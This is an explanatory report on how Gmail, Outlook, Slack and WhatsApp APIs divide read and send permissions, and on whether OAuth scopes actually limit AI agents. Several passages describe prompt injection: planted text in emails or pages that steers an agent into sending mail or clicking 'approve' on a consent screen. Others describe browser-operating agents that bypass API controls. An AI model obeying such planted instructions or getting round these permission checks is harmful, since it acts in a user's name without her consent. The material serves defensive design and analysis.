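# Separate read and send permissions in email, messaging and social platform APIs, and whether they constrain AI agents

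## How does software get permission to read or send on someone's behalf?

Email services, messaging apps and social networks let outside software work inside a user's account, normally through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or actions from another service. On most platforms, a read permission lets software view messages or posts, a separate send permission lets it send or publish them, and a program can hold one without the other. Many platforms also cap how much software may send, and review an application before the public can use it. These arrangements date from a time when a developer decided in advance what a program would do with a mailbox. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses each next action, now use the same permissions, and it is far from obvious that limits designed for earlier programs constrain them.

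Suppose a user wants Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to handle her Gmail. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, she picks Gmail from a list of connectors (the components that link an assistant to outside services), signs in to her Google account and grants the permissions. She grants them on a Google page. According to Google's *How user authorization works*, the page shows the application's name and logo, its privacy policy and terms, and the permissions it requests, with a checkbox beside each if there are several. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* confirms that these permissions include sending email. Once she agrees, Claude can search and read her mail, write drafts, and send, reply and forward.

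By default, Claude asks her before sending each message but not before reading. Engadget reports that the reading tools start out as "Always allow" and the tools that write or delete as "Needs approval", and that she can change either setting or block a tool altogether. In what Anthropic calls Auto mode, Claude can send messages without asking her unless an automated check flags them or her organisation requires approval, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Google plays no part in these approvals; its consent screen asked her once, at the start. If she later blocks sending in Claude's settings, Claude will not try to send, but the permission she gave at Google still covers sending.

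### From passwords to tokens

The consent screen is part of OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow an application to act on her account without giving it her password. Before OAuth, she would have typed her password into the other company's program, which kept it and logged in as her. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with this. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form, so a break-in at any of these companies exposed the password and everything it protected. Services had to keep supporting password logins despite their known weaknesses. The user could not limit a program to part of her account or to a period of time, and she could cut off one program only by changing her password, which cut off all the others too.

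The complaint about overly broad access matters most for reading and sending, because a password can't grant one without the other. Someone who gives a travel app her email password so it can look for flight bookings also lets it write to her boss from her account.

OAuth gives the application its own credential instead. Hardt distinguishes four parties. For Gmail, these are the user, the application, Google's authorisation server (which handles sign-in and consent) and the server that holds the mail. The version of the procedure that Google recommends works as follows.

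1. The application sends the user's browser to Google with its own identifier, a return address and a list of scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as "send email on your behalf".
2. Google signs the user in, if she is not signed in already, and shows her the consent screen. Whatever password she types, she types on Google's page.
3. If she agrees, Google sends the browser back to the application with a one-time code, which by Hardt's recommendation should last ten minutes at most. The application contacts Google directly, proves its own identity and swaps the code for an access token, the credential it will use from then on. This detour keeps the token out of the browser, where others might get hold of it.
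4. The application attaches the token to every API call.
5. On each call the service checks that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request.

The mail server enforces a read-only permission at the last step, by refusing any request to send from an application whose token only allows reading. It does this no matter how capable the model behind the request is or how good the reasons are. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a set of rules for linking AI applications to outside services, the server should answer with the error "insufficient_scope" and name the scopes the request needs. The same rules advise an application acting for a user to request the missing scopes in addition to those it already has, so a refusal may well lead to another consent screen.

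Access tokens are short-lived; the one in Hardt's example lasts an hour. Google can also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the application uses to get new access tokens, even when the user is away, without asking her to consent again each time. The application cannot use it to get a wider scope than she approved, but it can keep sending long after she has forgotten giving consent, until she withdraws it in her Google account settings.

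OAuth standardises the procedure for granting permission, but Hardt's standard leaves each service's authorisation server to define the scopes, so a platform need not separate reading from sending. Gmail has its own names for the two permissions, while other platforms divide them differently or barely at all. The user's choice at the consent screen also depends a good deal on the application. Google advises developers to check which scopes the user granted and disable features that need the others. By contrast, OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* directs users who left a box unticked to try again and choose "Select all". They may connect fewer Google apps, but must approve every requested permission for the ones they keep. Google's checkboxes therefore give ChatGPT users little more than a yes-or-no choice. Company accounts have more flexibility, because OpenAI requests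 the scopes needed for the actions that an administrator has left enabled.

### Acting for a user, or without one

The software described so far acts for one person who clicked a button, but some software runs without such a person. In Microsoft's documentation, a delegated permission lets an application act for a signed-in user and do only what that user may do. An application permission lets software act on its own, often across all of an organisation's accounts.

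Microsoft illustrates the difference between delegated and application permissions with Files.Read.All, which comes in both forms. The delegated version lets software acting on behalf of an employee named Tom read any file he can already open, including those colleagues have shared with him, while the application version lets it read any file in the organisation. Tom can usually consent to the delegated version himself, though his employer's policies may prevent it. Only a senior administrator can consent to the application version. Google's nearest equivalent is the service account, which belongs to an application instead of a person and needs no user's consent.

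An assistant that someone connects to her own mailbox acts on her behalf, and companies often point out that it can do no more than she can. Anthropic, for example, tells users that Claude mirrors their existing permissions. This is a real limit in a shared company drive where the user's own access is narrow. It restricts very little in a personal mailbox, because the owner can read everything in it and write to anyone. There, the assistant is limited only by its scope, the set of permissions she grants it.

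The standard advice is therefore to keep scopes small, following the principle of least privilege, which holds that software should have only the permissions its task needs. In one of Microsoft's examples, an application that only reads a user's profile should not also have permission to change it. Google adds that an application that can save events to a calendar should not ask for calendar access until the user presses the button to add an event. However, all this is only advice. Hardt writes that applications "should" request the minimal scope necessary, which in technical standards means a recommendation. Hardt also allows the service to grant less than the application asked for, but does not require it to.

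Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. The developer of a calendar tool knows what the tool is for, but the owner of an assistant gives it permissions first and thinks of tasks afterwards, so almost any permission can pass as one the assistant might need. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, describes authorising a flexible agent in advance as at odds with least privilege. That seems right, at least when the permission lasts longer than the task.

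### What a scope leaves out

Even the smallest scope is coarse. If a user asks her assistant to tell Maria that lunch has moved to one o'clock, the narrowest basic scope that works is permission to send email. That scope also allows the assistant to email everyone in the user's address book or send a letter of resignation.

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a scope as governing the operator (transfer, send) but leaving the operands (how much, to whom, saying what) open. In their example, a user wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, but the bank can only ask her whether the agent may make transfers. When a request arrives, the bank can see the amount and payee but can't check them against what she intended. The tokens are also usually bearer tokens, meaning that whoever holds one can use it without further proof of identity or intent.

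Sharma and colleagues think it is hopeless for services to offer finer scopes, because the combinations of recipients and amounts multiply and some values emerge only while the task is running. They would have the service check each operation against the user's stated task. Their case against finer scopes looks less complete for email than for payments. A scope that allowed sending only to people in the user's own organisation would be easy to define and would block a good deal of unwanted email, although it would still allow the resignation letter, since that goes to someone inside the organisation.

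With a basic scope, the assistant's own approval prompt is the only place the user sees a message's recipient and text before the assistant sends it, and she can turn that prompt off.

### Two routes to the same button

An agent can send that message in two ways. The first is through the API, where, in South's account, the agent works as a client application like any other. Anthropic's *Connectors overview* describes connectors as built on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. The model receives a list of tools with descriptions, which may include one for sending email. It picks that tool and fills in the recipient and text, the connector's software turns these into an API call carrying a token, and the mail service checks the token as usual. South notes that such tools are often wrappers around existing APIs. A mail service's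 scopes therefore limit an agent exactly as they limit a newsletter program. The protocol's own authorisation rules govern the link between the assistant and the connector's server, but South observed in 2025 that the link from that server to the service often relied on custom arrangements.

An agent can also work without a connector by viewing a website or program's interface, clicking and typing. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes the browser version as a loop in which software passes the current page to the model, the model returns an action such as a click, and the software carries out the action in the browser and starts again. If the user has already signed in to her mail in that browser, the agent works in her logged-in session. The browser attaches her cookies, the small pieces of data that keep her signed in, to every request, so the mail service treats each request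 as hers.

When an agent operates the user's logged-in browser, none of the OAuth procedure takes place. The agent requests no scopes, the user sees no consent screen, and the service has no token whose scope it could check. A browser session also has no read-only version, so it gives access about as broad as the old shared password did, although the agent need not learn the password. South concludes that such agents bypass all the traditional API-based controls, and that telling their actions from the user's is nearly impossible. If someone connects an assistant to her mailbox for reading only and then lets it operate her browser, it can also send mail as her unless its developer has added limits.

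Both routes leave the agent open to prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that the agent then treats as an instruction. Anyone who can write to the user can try to steer an agent that reads her mail, and a send permission or a logged-in session lets a steered agent act in her name. Hossen found that planted text can get an agent in a logged-in session to press "approve" on a consent screen, the one click in OAuth reserved for the account holder, so the screen route can also lead to API access.

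## How do Gmail and Outlook separate reading mail from sending it?

Gmail and Outlook both separate reading from sending, but they treat drafts differently. In Outlook, software can write a draft without being able to send it. In Gmail, every general scope for writing drafts also allows sending, so a user who wants an assistant to draft replies for her to check must also let it send them.

### Gmail's scopes

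Google classifies Gmail's scopes as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted, in increasing order. It reviews applications more heavily if they ask for a higher class. The table gives the main scopes as Google listed them in June 2026, except those for administrators and for add-ons (small programs that run inside Gmail).

| Scope | What it allows | Can it send? | Google's class |
|---|---|---|---|
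| gmail.labels | See and edit the user's labels | No | Non-sensitive |
| gmail.send | Send email on the user's behalf | Yes | Sensitive |
| gmail.metadata | View labels and headers (sender, subject and so on), but not the text | No | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | No | Restricted |
| gmail.insert | Add messages to the mailbox | No | Restricted |
| gmail.settings.basic | View and change settings and filters | No | Restricted |
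| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | Yes | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send email, but not delete it permanently at once | Yes | Restricted |
| mail.google.com | Read, compose, send and permanently delete all email | Yes | Restricted |

Google puts reading mail in a stricter class than sending it. An application needs a "restricted" scope even to see only senders and subject lines, but a "sensitive" scope is enough to send email to anyone as the user.

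This ranking follows from how Google defines the classes. A sensitive scope gives access to specific user data, and a restricted scope gives wide access to it. An application with only gmail.send can't read the mailbox, so by that standard it is fairly safe, whatever it writes. The ranking makes sense if the main worry is a company that copies its customers' mailboxes to its own servers. It also makes some sense for agents, because an agent with only gmail.send can't read incoming mail that a stranger might use to steer it. But hardly anyone wants an assistant that can send mail but not read it, and once an agent has both permissions, the lower-ranked send permission lets its mistakes reach other people.

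The gmail.compose scope covers both drafting and sending, possibly because ordinary mail programs, in which users write their own mail, need both. Google's *Create and send draft emails* describes creating, changing and sending a draft as successive steps. An agent that writes drafts for a person to approve doesn't need to send them, but Google has no general scope that allows drafting without sending. The add-on version of the scope also combines the two, though it works only while the user is interacting with the add-on.

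Because gmail.compose is restricted and gmail.send is not, software that leaves a draft for the user faces a heavier review than software that sends the message straight away. Pipedream, a company whose product links applications together, ran into this. In *Can You Create a Draft with a Gmail Action*, a thread on Pipedream's forum, someone asks for an action that would save a message as a draft instead of sending it. The answer was that Pipedream's main Gmail app could send but not draft, because Google treats drafting as more sensitive and the company didn't yet have the restricted scope. Google's ranking has some logic, since software that manages drafts can presumably see the user's own unfinished mail. But it encourages the wrong design for agents, because an agent that waits for a human to check its work needs the harder approval.

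The gmail.insert scope may offer a way around this, since it lets software add messages to the mailbox without sending anything. According to Google's *Gmail API release notes*, applications have been able to label inserted messages as drafts since March 2015. It is unclear whether Gmail then treats them as working drafts that the user can finish and send. Google's drafting tool for AI agents doesn't accept gmail.insert. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* says the tool requires gmail.compose, gmail.modify or mail.google.com, all of which allow sending. Google could presumably add a scope for drafts alone. In 2015 it introduced separate scopes for labels and for inserting messages, partly for applications that didn't need the full mailbox, and in 2016 it added one for metadata.

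The permission to send is easiest to overlook in gmail.modify. This is the natural scope for a program that labels newsletters or moves old mail to the trash, and it allows sending even though such a program doesn't need it. The gmail.labels scope sounds safer, but it covers only the labels themselves, not the messages under them. Google's description of gmail.modify mentions sending, but a user who doesn't read it carefully may well not expect a program that tidies her inbox to have that permission.

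### The older mail protocols

Many mail programs don't use Gmail's API. They fetch mail through IMAP or POP and send it through SMTP, protocols that predate OAuth and work with almost any mail provider. Although fetching and sending use different protocols, Google's *Restricted Scopes* places any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP under a single scope, mail.google.com, the broadest in the table. A program that only sends invoices through SMTP therefore also gets permission to read and erase the whole mailbox, and a backup program that only fetches mail through IMAP also gets permission to send.

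Google advises developers to request the mail.google.com scope only if they need to delete mail immediately and permanently, because narrower scopes cover everything else in the Gmail API. A developer who connects an agent to Gmail through a general-purpose mail library has no narrower scope to choose, so any separation between reading and sending comes from the developer's own code.

Microsoft divides reading from sending more than Google does. It has separate permissions for IMAP, for POP and for sending through SMTP, so an organisation can let a program do one without the others. But for Microsoft's own older interface, Exchange Web Services, the permission that lets software work without a signed-in user gives full access to all of an organisation's mailboxes.

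### Outlook's permissions

Newer software reaches Outlook mail through Microsoft Graph, the API for mail, files and other data in Microsoft's services. As of June 2026, Microsoft divides access to a user's mail among four main permissions:

- Mail.ReadBasic lets an application see messages without their text or attachments.
- Mail.Read lets it see whole messages.
- Mail.ReadWrite lets it create, read, update and delete messages. Microsoft's description adds that it "does not include permission to send mail".
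- Mail.Send lets it send messages and save copies in the Sent Items folder.

Versions of these ending in ".Shared" extend them to mail that colleagues have shared with the user.

In Outlook, the Mail.ReadWrite permission lets an application create drafts, but Mail.Send does not. In *Create draft message*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Crespo described an application that could read and send mail but got an "access denied" error whenever it tried to save a draft. In January 2023 another member confirmed that granting Mail.ReadWrite had solved the problem. An application can therefore have permission to draft without permission to send, or the reverse.

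Mail.ReadWrite is still broad, because an application can't get permission to create drafts without also being able to read and delete all other mail. A developer posting as poiuytrez (2021), in *Mail.Write permission granularity*, asked Microsoft for a write-only permission, citing gmail.insert as an example. Microsoft's June 2026 list has no such permission for mail.

Mail.ReadWrite has also let software change messages that the user has already received. An agent without permission to send could alter the bank details in an invoice the user is about to pay. According to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026), from 31 December 2026 an application will need a further permission, Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite, to change the subject, text or recipients of anything other than a draft. That permission requires an administrator's consent.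 Mail.ReadWrite will still cover drafts.

In company accounts, Microsoft also restricts reading more tightly than sending, but it does this by limiting who may consent. Under the default policy in Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, as of March 2026, employees can approve most delegated permissions for themselves. The exceptions include Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.ReadBasic, along with access through IMAP, POP and Exchange Web Services, but not Mail.Send. An employee of a company that uses this policy can therefore let an unfamiliar application send mail as her, but she needs an administrator's approval before it can see her subject lines.

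Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) announced the policy that October as a way to give administrators more control over which outside applications reach mail and chat content. People who had already approved an application could keep using it, and a companion policy exempts popular mail programs such as Apple Mail and Thunderbird. A later notice, Microsoft's *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs*, extends the list to contacts and tasks but not to sending. Microsoft, like Google, seems concerned with who can get at the data. An organisation that wanted to keep agents from sending mail could write its own policy and add Mail.Send to the exceptions.

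### Permission to send as anyone in a company

Mail.Send also exists as an application permission, which lets software send mail as any user in the organisation. A company that grants this permission so that a program can email a weekly report from one address also lets the program send mail from the chief executive's address.

Companies seem to grant unrestricted use of Mail.Send quite often. Microsoft is ending password logins for sending through SMTP, so administrators have to update old scripts that rely on them, and switching to Mail.Send is often the easiest fix. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* warns that people in a hurry are tempted to grant the permission without limits. Many scripts still have unrestricted use of it more than three years after Microsoft introduced a way to narrow it, which the article takes as a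 sign that many script developers don't know they can limit it.

An administrator can narrow it with role-based access control for applications, a feature of Exchange Online, the mail service behind Outlook's company accounts. The article's example is a program that emails notices about the health of Microsoft's services and needs to send from one mailbox. The administrator sets up the access control in four steps.

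1. She registers the program in Entra ID, Microsoft's system for managing identities and permissions, and does not give it Mail.Send there.
2. In Exchange Online, she creates a service principal, an entry that points to the registered program.
3. She defines a management scope, which is a filter that picks out certain mailboxes. Here it picks out the one with the right display name.
4. She assigns the program the role "Application Mail.Send" over that management scope.

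The program can then send only from that mailbox, but it can still write to anyone. Despite its name, the RecipientRestrictionFilter setting in the third step's command selects which mailboxes the program may use, not who may receive its mail. An organisation therefore could not use this feature to restrict its agent to emailing colleagues.

Administrators can easily cancel the restriction by accident, because a program can use any mailbox that either Entra ID or Exchange Online allows. If the program already has Mail.Send for every mailbox in Entra ID, and an administrator adds an Exchange Online role that covers one mailbox, the program can still send from all of them. For this reason, Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*, as of March 2026, tells administrators to remove the Entra ID grant. Tony Redmond, who tried the feature in preview in 2022, gave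 the same warning about Mail.Read in Practical 365's *RBAC for Applications Only for Exchange Online*.

The command for testing the set-up won't reveal this mistake, because it ignores permissions granted in Entra ID. It can report that the program can't access a mailbox when the program can still send from it. An older tool, the application access policy, does limit grants made in Entra ID, but Microsoft is replacing it, and Redmond reported that an organisation could have only 300 such policies. Exchange Online also caches each application's permissions, and can take up to two hours to register a change for an active application. An administrator who removes the sending role from a misbehaving agent may have to wait that long for the change to take effect.

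Role-based access control does nothing about delegated permissions, which already reach only the mailboxes open to the signed-in user.

### An agent that drafts but never sends

Suppose a user wants an agent to sort her mail and prepare replies, and wants to press "send" herself every time.

In Outlook, an agent that drafts replies but can't send them needs the delegated permission Mail.ReadWrite. It may also ask for offline_access, which only lets it keep working while the user is away. It can then read a client's message, move it to the right folder and save a reply in the user's drafts folder. If a planted instruction or its own error leads the agent to try to send the reply, Microsoft's server rejects the request because the agent's token doesn't include Mail.Send. The user opens the draft, corrects it if necessary and sends it. In a company account under the default policy, an administrator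 has to approve the agent's access first, though an agent that could only send wouldn't need this approval.

A company might instead run the agent centrally, with no user signed in. The administrator would then assign the agent the "Application Mail.ReadWrite" role for the relevant mailboxes and make sure the agent had no mail permissions in Entra ID. She would need to avoid the "Application Mail Full Access" role, which also allows sending.

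In Outlook, an agent that has permission to edit drafts but not to send mail can't send anything itself, though the user may still send its drafts without reading them. The agent can also edit drafts the user wrote, including the recipients. If she approves thirty drafts a day at a glance, withholding the send permission protects her less than it appears to.

No set of Gmail permissions gives the same result. To sort messages and write drafts, the agent needs gmail.modify, which includes sending. Replacing it with gmail.readonly and gmail.compose would still let the agent send, because gmail.compose includes sending too. Gmail's API will accept the agent's request to send, so something other than the permissions has to stop it.

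In April 2026, Google released a preview of a server that gives AI agents Gmail tools through the Model Context Protocol. According to Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, in August 2026 agents could use these tools to search, read and label mail and to create drafts, but not to send anything. Yet the set-up instructions had the developer request gmail.compose, which also allows sending, so the user's consent covered sending too. Anyone who held the token could have sent mail by calling Gmail's ordinary API.

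By 4 December 2026, Google had added tools to send, reply and forward. The instructions now also list gmail.modify among the scopes to request, and developers have to mark their software as an AI agent when they register it. The permission users gave in August already allowed sending, but the agent couldn't send because Google hadn't given it a tool to do so. Google could therefore add sending without defining a new scope.

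With the new tools, Google's server requests the user's approval before a sensitive action such as sending, subject to settings that she and any administrator control. The approval prompts in Claude described earlier come from Anthropic, whereas these come from the mail provider and concern a particular message. That is closer to what she wants than any Gmail scope. However, the server sends its request to the AI application, so she depends on that application to show it to her accurately. The prompts are also a feature of this server and not of the scope, so an agent that used the same token with the ordinary Gmail API would presumably meet no prompt.

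For applications that can't display these prompts, Google provides a second server address that offers only the tools and results that work without approval under its default policy. Since Google requires approval for sending, an agent connected there should be able to draft but not send ordinary mail. This is probably the closest Google now offers to a draft-only connection. It too works only if the agent can't use its token any other way. A developer can get a similar result by putting a small program between the model and Gmail that holds the token and offers only labelling and drafting. That protection is weak if the agent can run code on the machine where the token is stored.

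Google lets company administrators restrict an agent in Workspace, its suite for organisations, to particular scopes. But the gmail.compose scope covers both drafting and sending, so administrators can't use this control to let an agent draft emails without also letting it send them.

If the user wants Gmail itself to block the agent from sending mail, she has to give up having it save drafts in her mailbox. An agent with gmail.readonly can still show suggested replies in its own window for her to copy into Gmail. If she also grants gmail.settings.basic, the agent can create filters that file new messages by fixed rules, but it can't judge how to file each message as it arrives. Granting this permission needs some care, because a filter can also forward mail to an address the user has already confirmed.

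## Who may send messages through Slack and WhatsApp?

In Slack, a person can let an assistant post under her name, much as she can in Gmail or Outlook. WhatsApp's official API serves only businesses, so she can't use it to let an assistant read her chats or write to her friends. A business can automate its own WhatsApp messages, but Meta, which owns WhatsApp, restricts whom it may message, when and, for some messages, what it may say. In October 2025 Meta also barred companies from using the API to offer general-purpose AI assistants, and the European Commission later ordered Meta to restore their access.

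### Reading and posting in Slack

Slack is a workplace messaging service. An organisation has a shared workspace, where people write in public channels, private channels, direct messages between two people and group direct messages.

| Kind of conversation | Scope for reading history | Scope for AI search | Scope for posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public channel | channels:history | search:read.public | chat:write |
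| Private channel | groups:history | search:read.private | chat:write |
| Direct message | im:history | search:read.im | chat:write |
| Group direct message | mpim:history | search:read.mpim | chat:write |

Slack's API call for reading past messages, *conversations.history*, has a separate scope for each kind of conversation, so an organisation can let an assistant summarise its public channels without letting it see direct messages. The call for posting, *chat.postMessage*, requires the same scope, chat:write, for every kind of conversation. An assistant that can read only public channels can still send direct messages if it has chat:write, and no version of that scope limits it to one channel or recipient.

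In February 2026, Slack replaced the single scope for its AI search method with the four in the table (Slack, 2026). An application must have the public-channel scope, and the user decides whether to add private channels or direct messages. Slack said it wanted more control over the data that AI applications can reach, but it left posting under one scope. Google and Microsoft also restrict reading more tightly than sending, and Slack seems to share their view that reading is the greater danger.

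Two further Slack scopes extend chat:write. The *chat:write.public scope* lets an application post in public channels it has not joined. Without it, someone has to add the application to a channel first. The *chat:write.customize scope* lets an application choose the name and picture shown on its messages.

The chat:write.customize scope lets an application post a message that appears to come from a colleague, with her name and profile photo. Slack's rules allow this only if she has given permission and done something to prompt the message. But the application supplies the name and photo itself, and Slack doesn't describe any step where she confirms them. An agent that only posts its own updates doesn't need this scope.

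### Whose name a Slack message carries

The effect of chat:write depends on the token that carries it. Ussery (2026), a Slack engineer, explains in *Bot and user tokens explained* that the scope lets an application post as itself with a bot token and as the authorising user with a user token. Slack once had separate scopes for these, chat:write:bot and chat:write:user, but Slack's *chat:write scope* replaced both. The scope's name therefore no longer shows whether messages will appear to come from the application or the user.

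| | Bot token | User token |
|---|---|---|
| Name on the message | The application's, unless it also has chat:write.customize | The user's |
| History it can read | Conversations the bot belongs to | The user's private conversations and all public channels |
| Channels it can post in | Those the bot belongs to, or any public channel with chat:write.public | Those the user belongs to |
| If the organisation closes the user's account | Keeps working | Stops working |

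When an app posts with a bot token, colleagues can normally see that software wrote the message, and an organisation can control what the bot reads by choosing which channels to add it to. The bot can't post in a direct conversation between two people unless one of them invokes it there, for example by typing one of its commands. But it can start its own direct conversation with someone in the workspace, so keeping it out of most channels doesn't stop it from messaging the people in them individually.

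With a user token, Slack's *channels:history scope* lets an assistant read every public channel, including those the user has never joined. Slack officially describes the scope as covering public channels "that your Slack app has been added to", which is accurate only for bot tokens. Someone who relied on that description would underestimate how much her assistant could read and how many colleagues could write text that reaches it.

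Ussery recommends bot tokens for most purposes and user tokens only where a feature needs them. But Slack's official Model Context Protocol server, which assistants such as Claude and Perplexity can connect to, relies on user tokens. Its tools can search, read channels, and send and schedule messages, and Slack lists the scopes each tool needs on the user's token. This makes sense for reading, because an assistant can hardly answer questions about someone's work if it can't see her conversations. But anything the assistant sends also appears under her name, so a colleague may think she decided to send something that was the assistant's mistake.

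The server has separate permissions for reading and sending, so an assistant with the history scopes but not chat:write can read messages but not post them. Slack also offers a tool for drafting messages, which the user previews inside the assistant. An assistant without chat:write could therefore still draft a reply for the user to copy into Slack, if the assistant's developer supports connecting without that scope.

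In Slack's sample application for this server, the user token includes the chat:write permission. Each new chat offers the user a ready-made prompt that posts a message to the #general channel on their behalf. The sample code calls an OpenAI model and sets the option for approving tool use to "never". A developer who copies the code without changing that setting gets an agent that can post as its user without first showing them the message.

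Administrators can approve or refuse each assistant that connects to the server. Slack rejects messages to read-only channels and from people barred from posting by the workspace's settings. These restrictions apply to the agent too, because it acts as the user. An organisation can stop an employee's agent from posting company-wide announcements by barring the employee from posting them. Microsoft's Mail.Send permission has no equivalent restriction for email. Slack also limits how fast applications may post and reviews those in its Marketplace.

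Slack has a narrower kind of credential for automated workflows. According to Slack's *Tokens*, a workflow token lasts at most 15 minutes and ends sooner if its step finishes or fails. It can let a bot see a private channel that the bot doesn't belong to, but only if the person who started the workflow is in that channel and either started the workflow there or picked the channel from a form. The token doesn't let the bot act as that person. This comes much closer to least privilege than a user token does, since the access covers one task and a channel the user chose. It would suit an assistant less well if it had to work out for itself which conversations mattered.

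### WhatsApp's API is for businesses

WhatsApp has no such tokens for someone who wants an assistant to answer her family. Meta's *About the WhatsApp Business Platform* describes the API as a way for businesses to communicate with customers at scale. A developer needs a business portfolio (which holds a company's Meta accounts), a WhatsApp account for the company's phone numbers, and a Messaging account for its message templates and billing. The API sends messages from a business phone number and passes on the messages people send to that number.

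As of September 2026, none of the tokens in Meta's *Access Tokens Guide* represents a personal WhatsApp account. System user tokens represent a business or people within it, and let automated services run without anyone present. Business integration tokens let a partner company act for its clients. Developers mostly use "user access tokens", which expire within hours, to send a first test message through the business API. Despite their name, these tokens don't provide the kind of delegated access that Gmail and Outlook offer.

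An ordinary user therefore can't let an assistant read or send messages on her personal account through the API that Meta documents. Meta also prohibits unauthorised third-party tools. She could register a business and give her assistant a business number, but the assistant would write to her friends from that number and wouldn't see the chats on her personal one.

WhatsApp doesn't separate read and send permissions for businesses. Meta's *Permissions* lists one permission, whatsapp_business_messaging, for both sending any type of message and receiving messages. Another, whatsapp_business_management, covers matters such as templates, phone numbers and statistics. A company can limit a system user to certain accounts, or to viewing things such as template data. But if it wants software only to sort incoming complaints, the permission needed to receive them also allows the software to reply.

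The lack of a read-only permission matters less on WhatsApp than it would in Gmail. An agent with access to someone's mailbox may see years of emails from their doctor, bank and relatives, whereas a hotel's WhatsApp agent sees what people chose to write to the hotel. Meta mainly restricts sending.

### When a business may write, and what it may say

Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy*, as updated in September 2026, lets a business message a person only if she has given it her phone number or username and confirmed that she wants to hear from it. Meta calls this opt-in. Since November 2024, a general agreement to receive messages has been enough, even if it doesn't mention WhatsApp.

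Meta's *Get opt-in for WhatsApp* requires a business to give its name and state clearly that the person is agreeing to receive messages from it. The business can collect this agreement by text message, on a website, through a telephone menu or on paper. A hotel, for example, could ask for it on its check-in form.

Meta leaves the business responsible for obtaining this agreement. A request to send a message contains the recipient's number and the message, but no proof that the recipient opted in, so the rule is not enforced on every call the way an OAuth scope is. Meta can review how a business collects agreement, but it often does so only after people have complained. An agent working from an old or badly kept customer list could write to people who never agreed, and Meta might learn of it only when they blocked or reported the business.

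Meta's systems do enforce a time limit on free-form messages. According to Meta's *Service messages*, a 24-hour "customer service window" opens when someone messages or calls a business, and it restarts with each new message or call. While the window is open, the business can write to that person in its own words without prior approval. After it closes, the business can send only message templates that Meta has approved.

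For example, a guest writes to a hotel at 3 p.m. on Monday to ask about parking. The hotel's agent can answer her freely until 3 p.m. on Tuesday. If she writes "thanks" at 8 p.m. on Monday, that deadline moves to 8 p.m. on Tuesday. If the agent learns on Thursday that the car park has closed, it can tell her only through a template.

A business prepares a template in advance and can change details, such as a name or a booking date, when it sends the message. Meta can approve, reject or later pause the template, and the business may use it only for its stated purpose. Templates have separate types for marketing, practical updates such as shipping notices, and login codes. An agent writing outside the window therefore chooses among messages whose basic wording Meta has already seen.

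Businesses may automate their replies inside the window, but they must give customers a prompt and clear way to get further help. They can meet this requirement by transferring the chat to a human or by offering a phone number, an email address, a support form or a visit to a shop, so a customer may not be able to reach a person in the chat.

Sharma and colleagues criticized OAuth scopes for permitting an action without limiting its recipients or content. WhatsApp's rules partly limit both. If a stranger plants an instruction in a message to the hotel's agent, his message opens a window only between the hotel and himself. The agent might tell him something it shouldn't, but he can't use it to send his own text to the hotel's entire customer list. The agent could still send approved templates to other customers and write freely to everyone who had contacted the hotel in the past day, which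 at a busy hotel would be a fair number of people.

Inside an open window, Meta doesn't approve the wording before a message goes out, so an agent can quote the wrong price or promise a refund the hotel doesn't offer. Meta detects bad messages mainly through recipients' reactions, such as blocks and reports, and can restrict a business that gets too many. It also caps how many people a business may contact outside open windows.

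### Meta's ban on general-purpose assistants

AI companies used this business API to offer their assistants on WhatsApp. A user could write to ChatGPT there as she might write to a hotel. Ribera, who is in charge of competition policy at the European Commission, also names Perplexity and two smaller services, Luzia and Poke, in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). These assistants wrote from their own business numbers, and the API didn't let them read the user's other chats or write to her friends as her. The dispute that followed was therefore about which companies could send messages in their own name.

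On 15 October 2025, Meta added a clause about "AI Providers" to its WhatsApp business terms. As 9to5Mac quotes it, the clause barred them from using the platform to offer AI when that was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". Meta would decide "in its sole discretion" what counted as primary. According to GREEN-API's *AI Changes to WhatsApp terms*, the clause applied to new accounts immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026.

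The clause distinguished between services by their purpose, which API permissions could not do. A hotel could keep using an OpenAI model to answer its guests, but OpenAI couldn't use the same API to offer ChatGPT, even though both would need the same permission and might send exactly the same kind of request. Meta AI, Meta's own assistant, was unaffected because it is part of WhatsApp and doesn't use the business platform.

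Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants* reports that Meta said it had designed the API for companies to communicate with their customers, not to distribute assistants. This explanation is partly plausible, because someone may chat with a general assistant all day, while a hotel's guests write occasionally, and Meta did not charge the assistants' providers for access. But a wish to limit the load on its systems would not explain why Meta closed the API to such assistants altogether instead of capping or charging for heavy use.

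The Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025. Italy's competition authority imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply while a case is under way. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*, the authority cited Meta's exclusive access to an "enormous" number of users at a time when AI companies had "unrepeatable" opportunities to train their models. *WhatsApp AI policy in 2026* (Sarram, 2025, since updated) reports that Meta exempted Italian phone numbers in January 2026, then exempted Brazilian numbers after Brazil's competition regulator ordered it to suspend the policy. Elsewhere the ban took effect on 15 January as planned.

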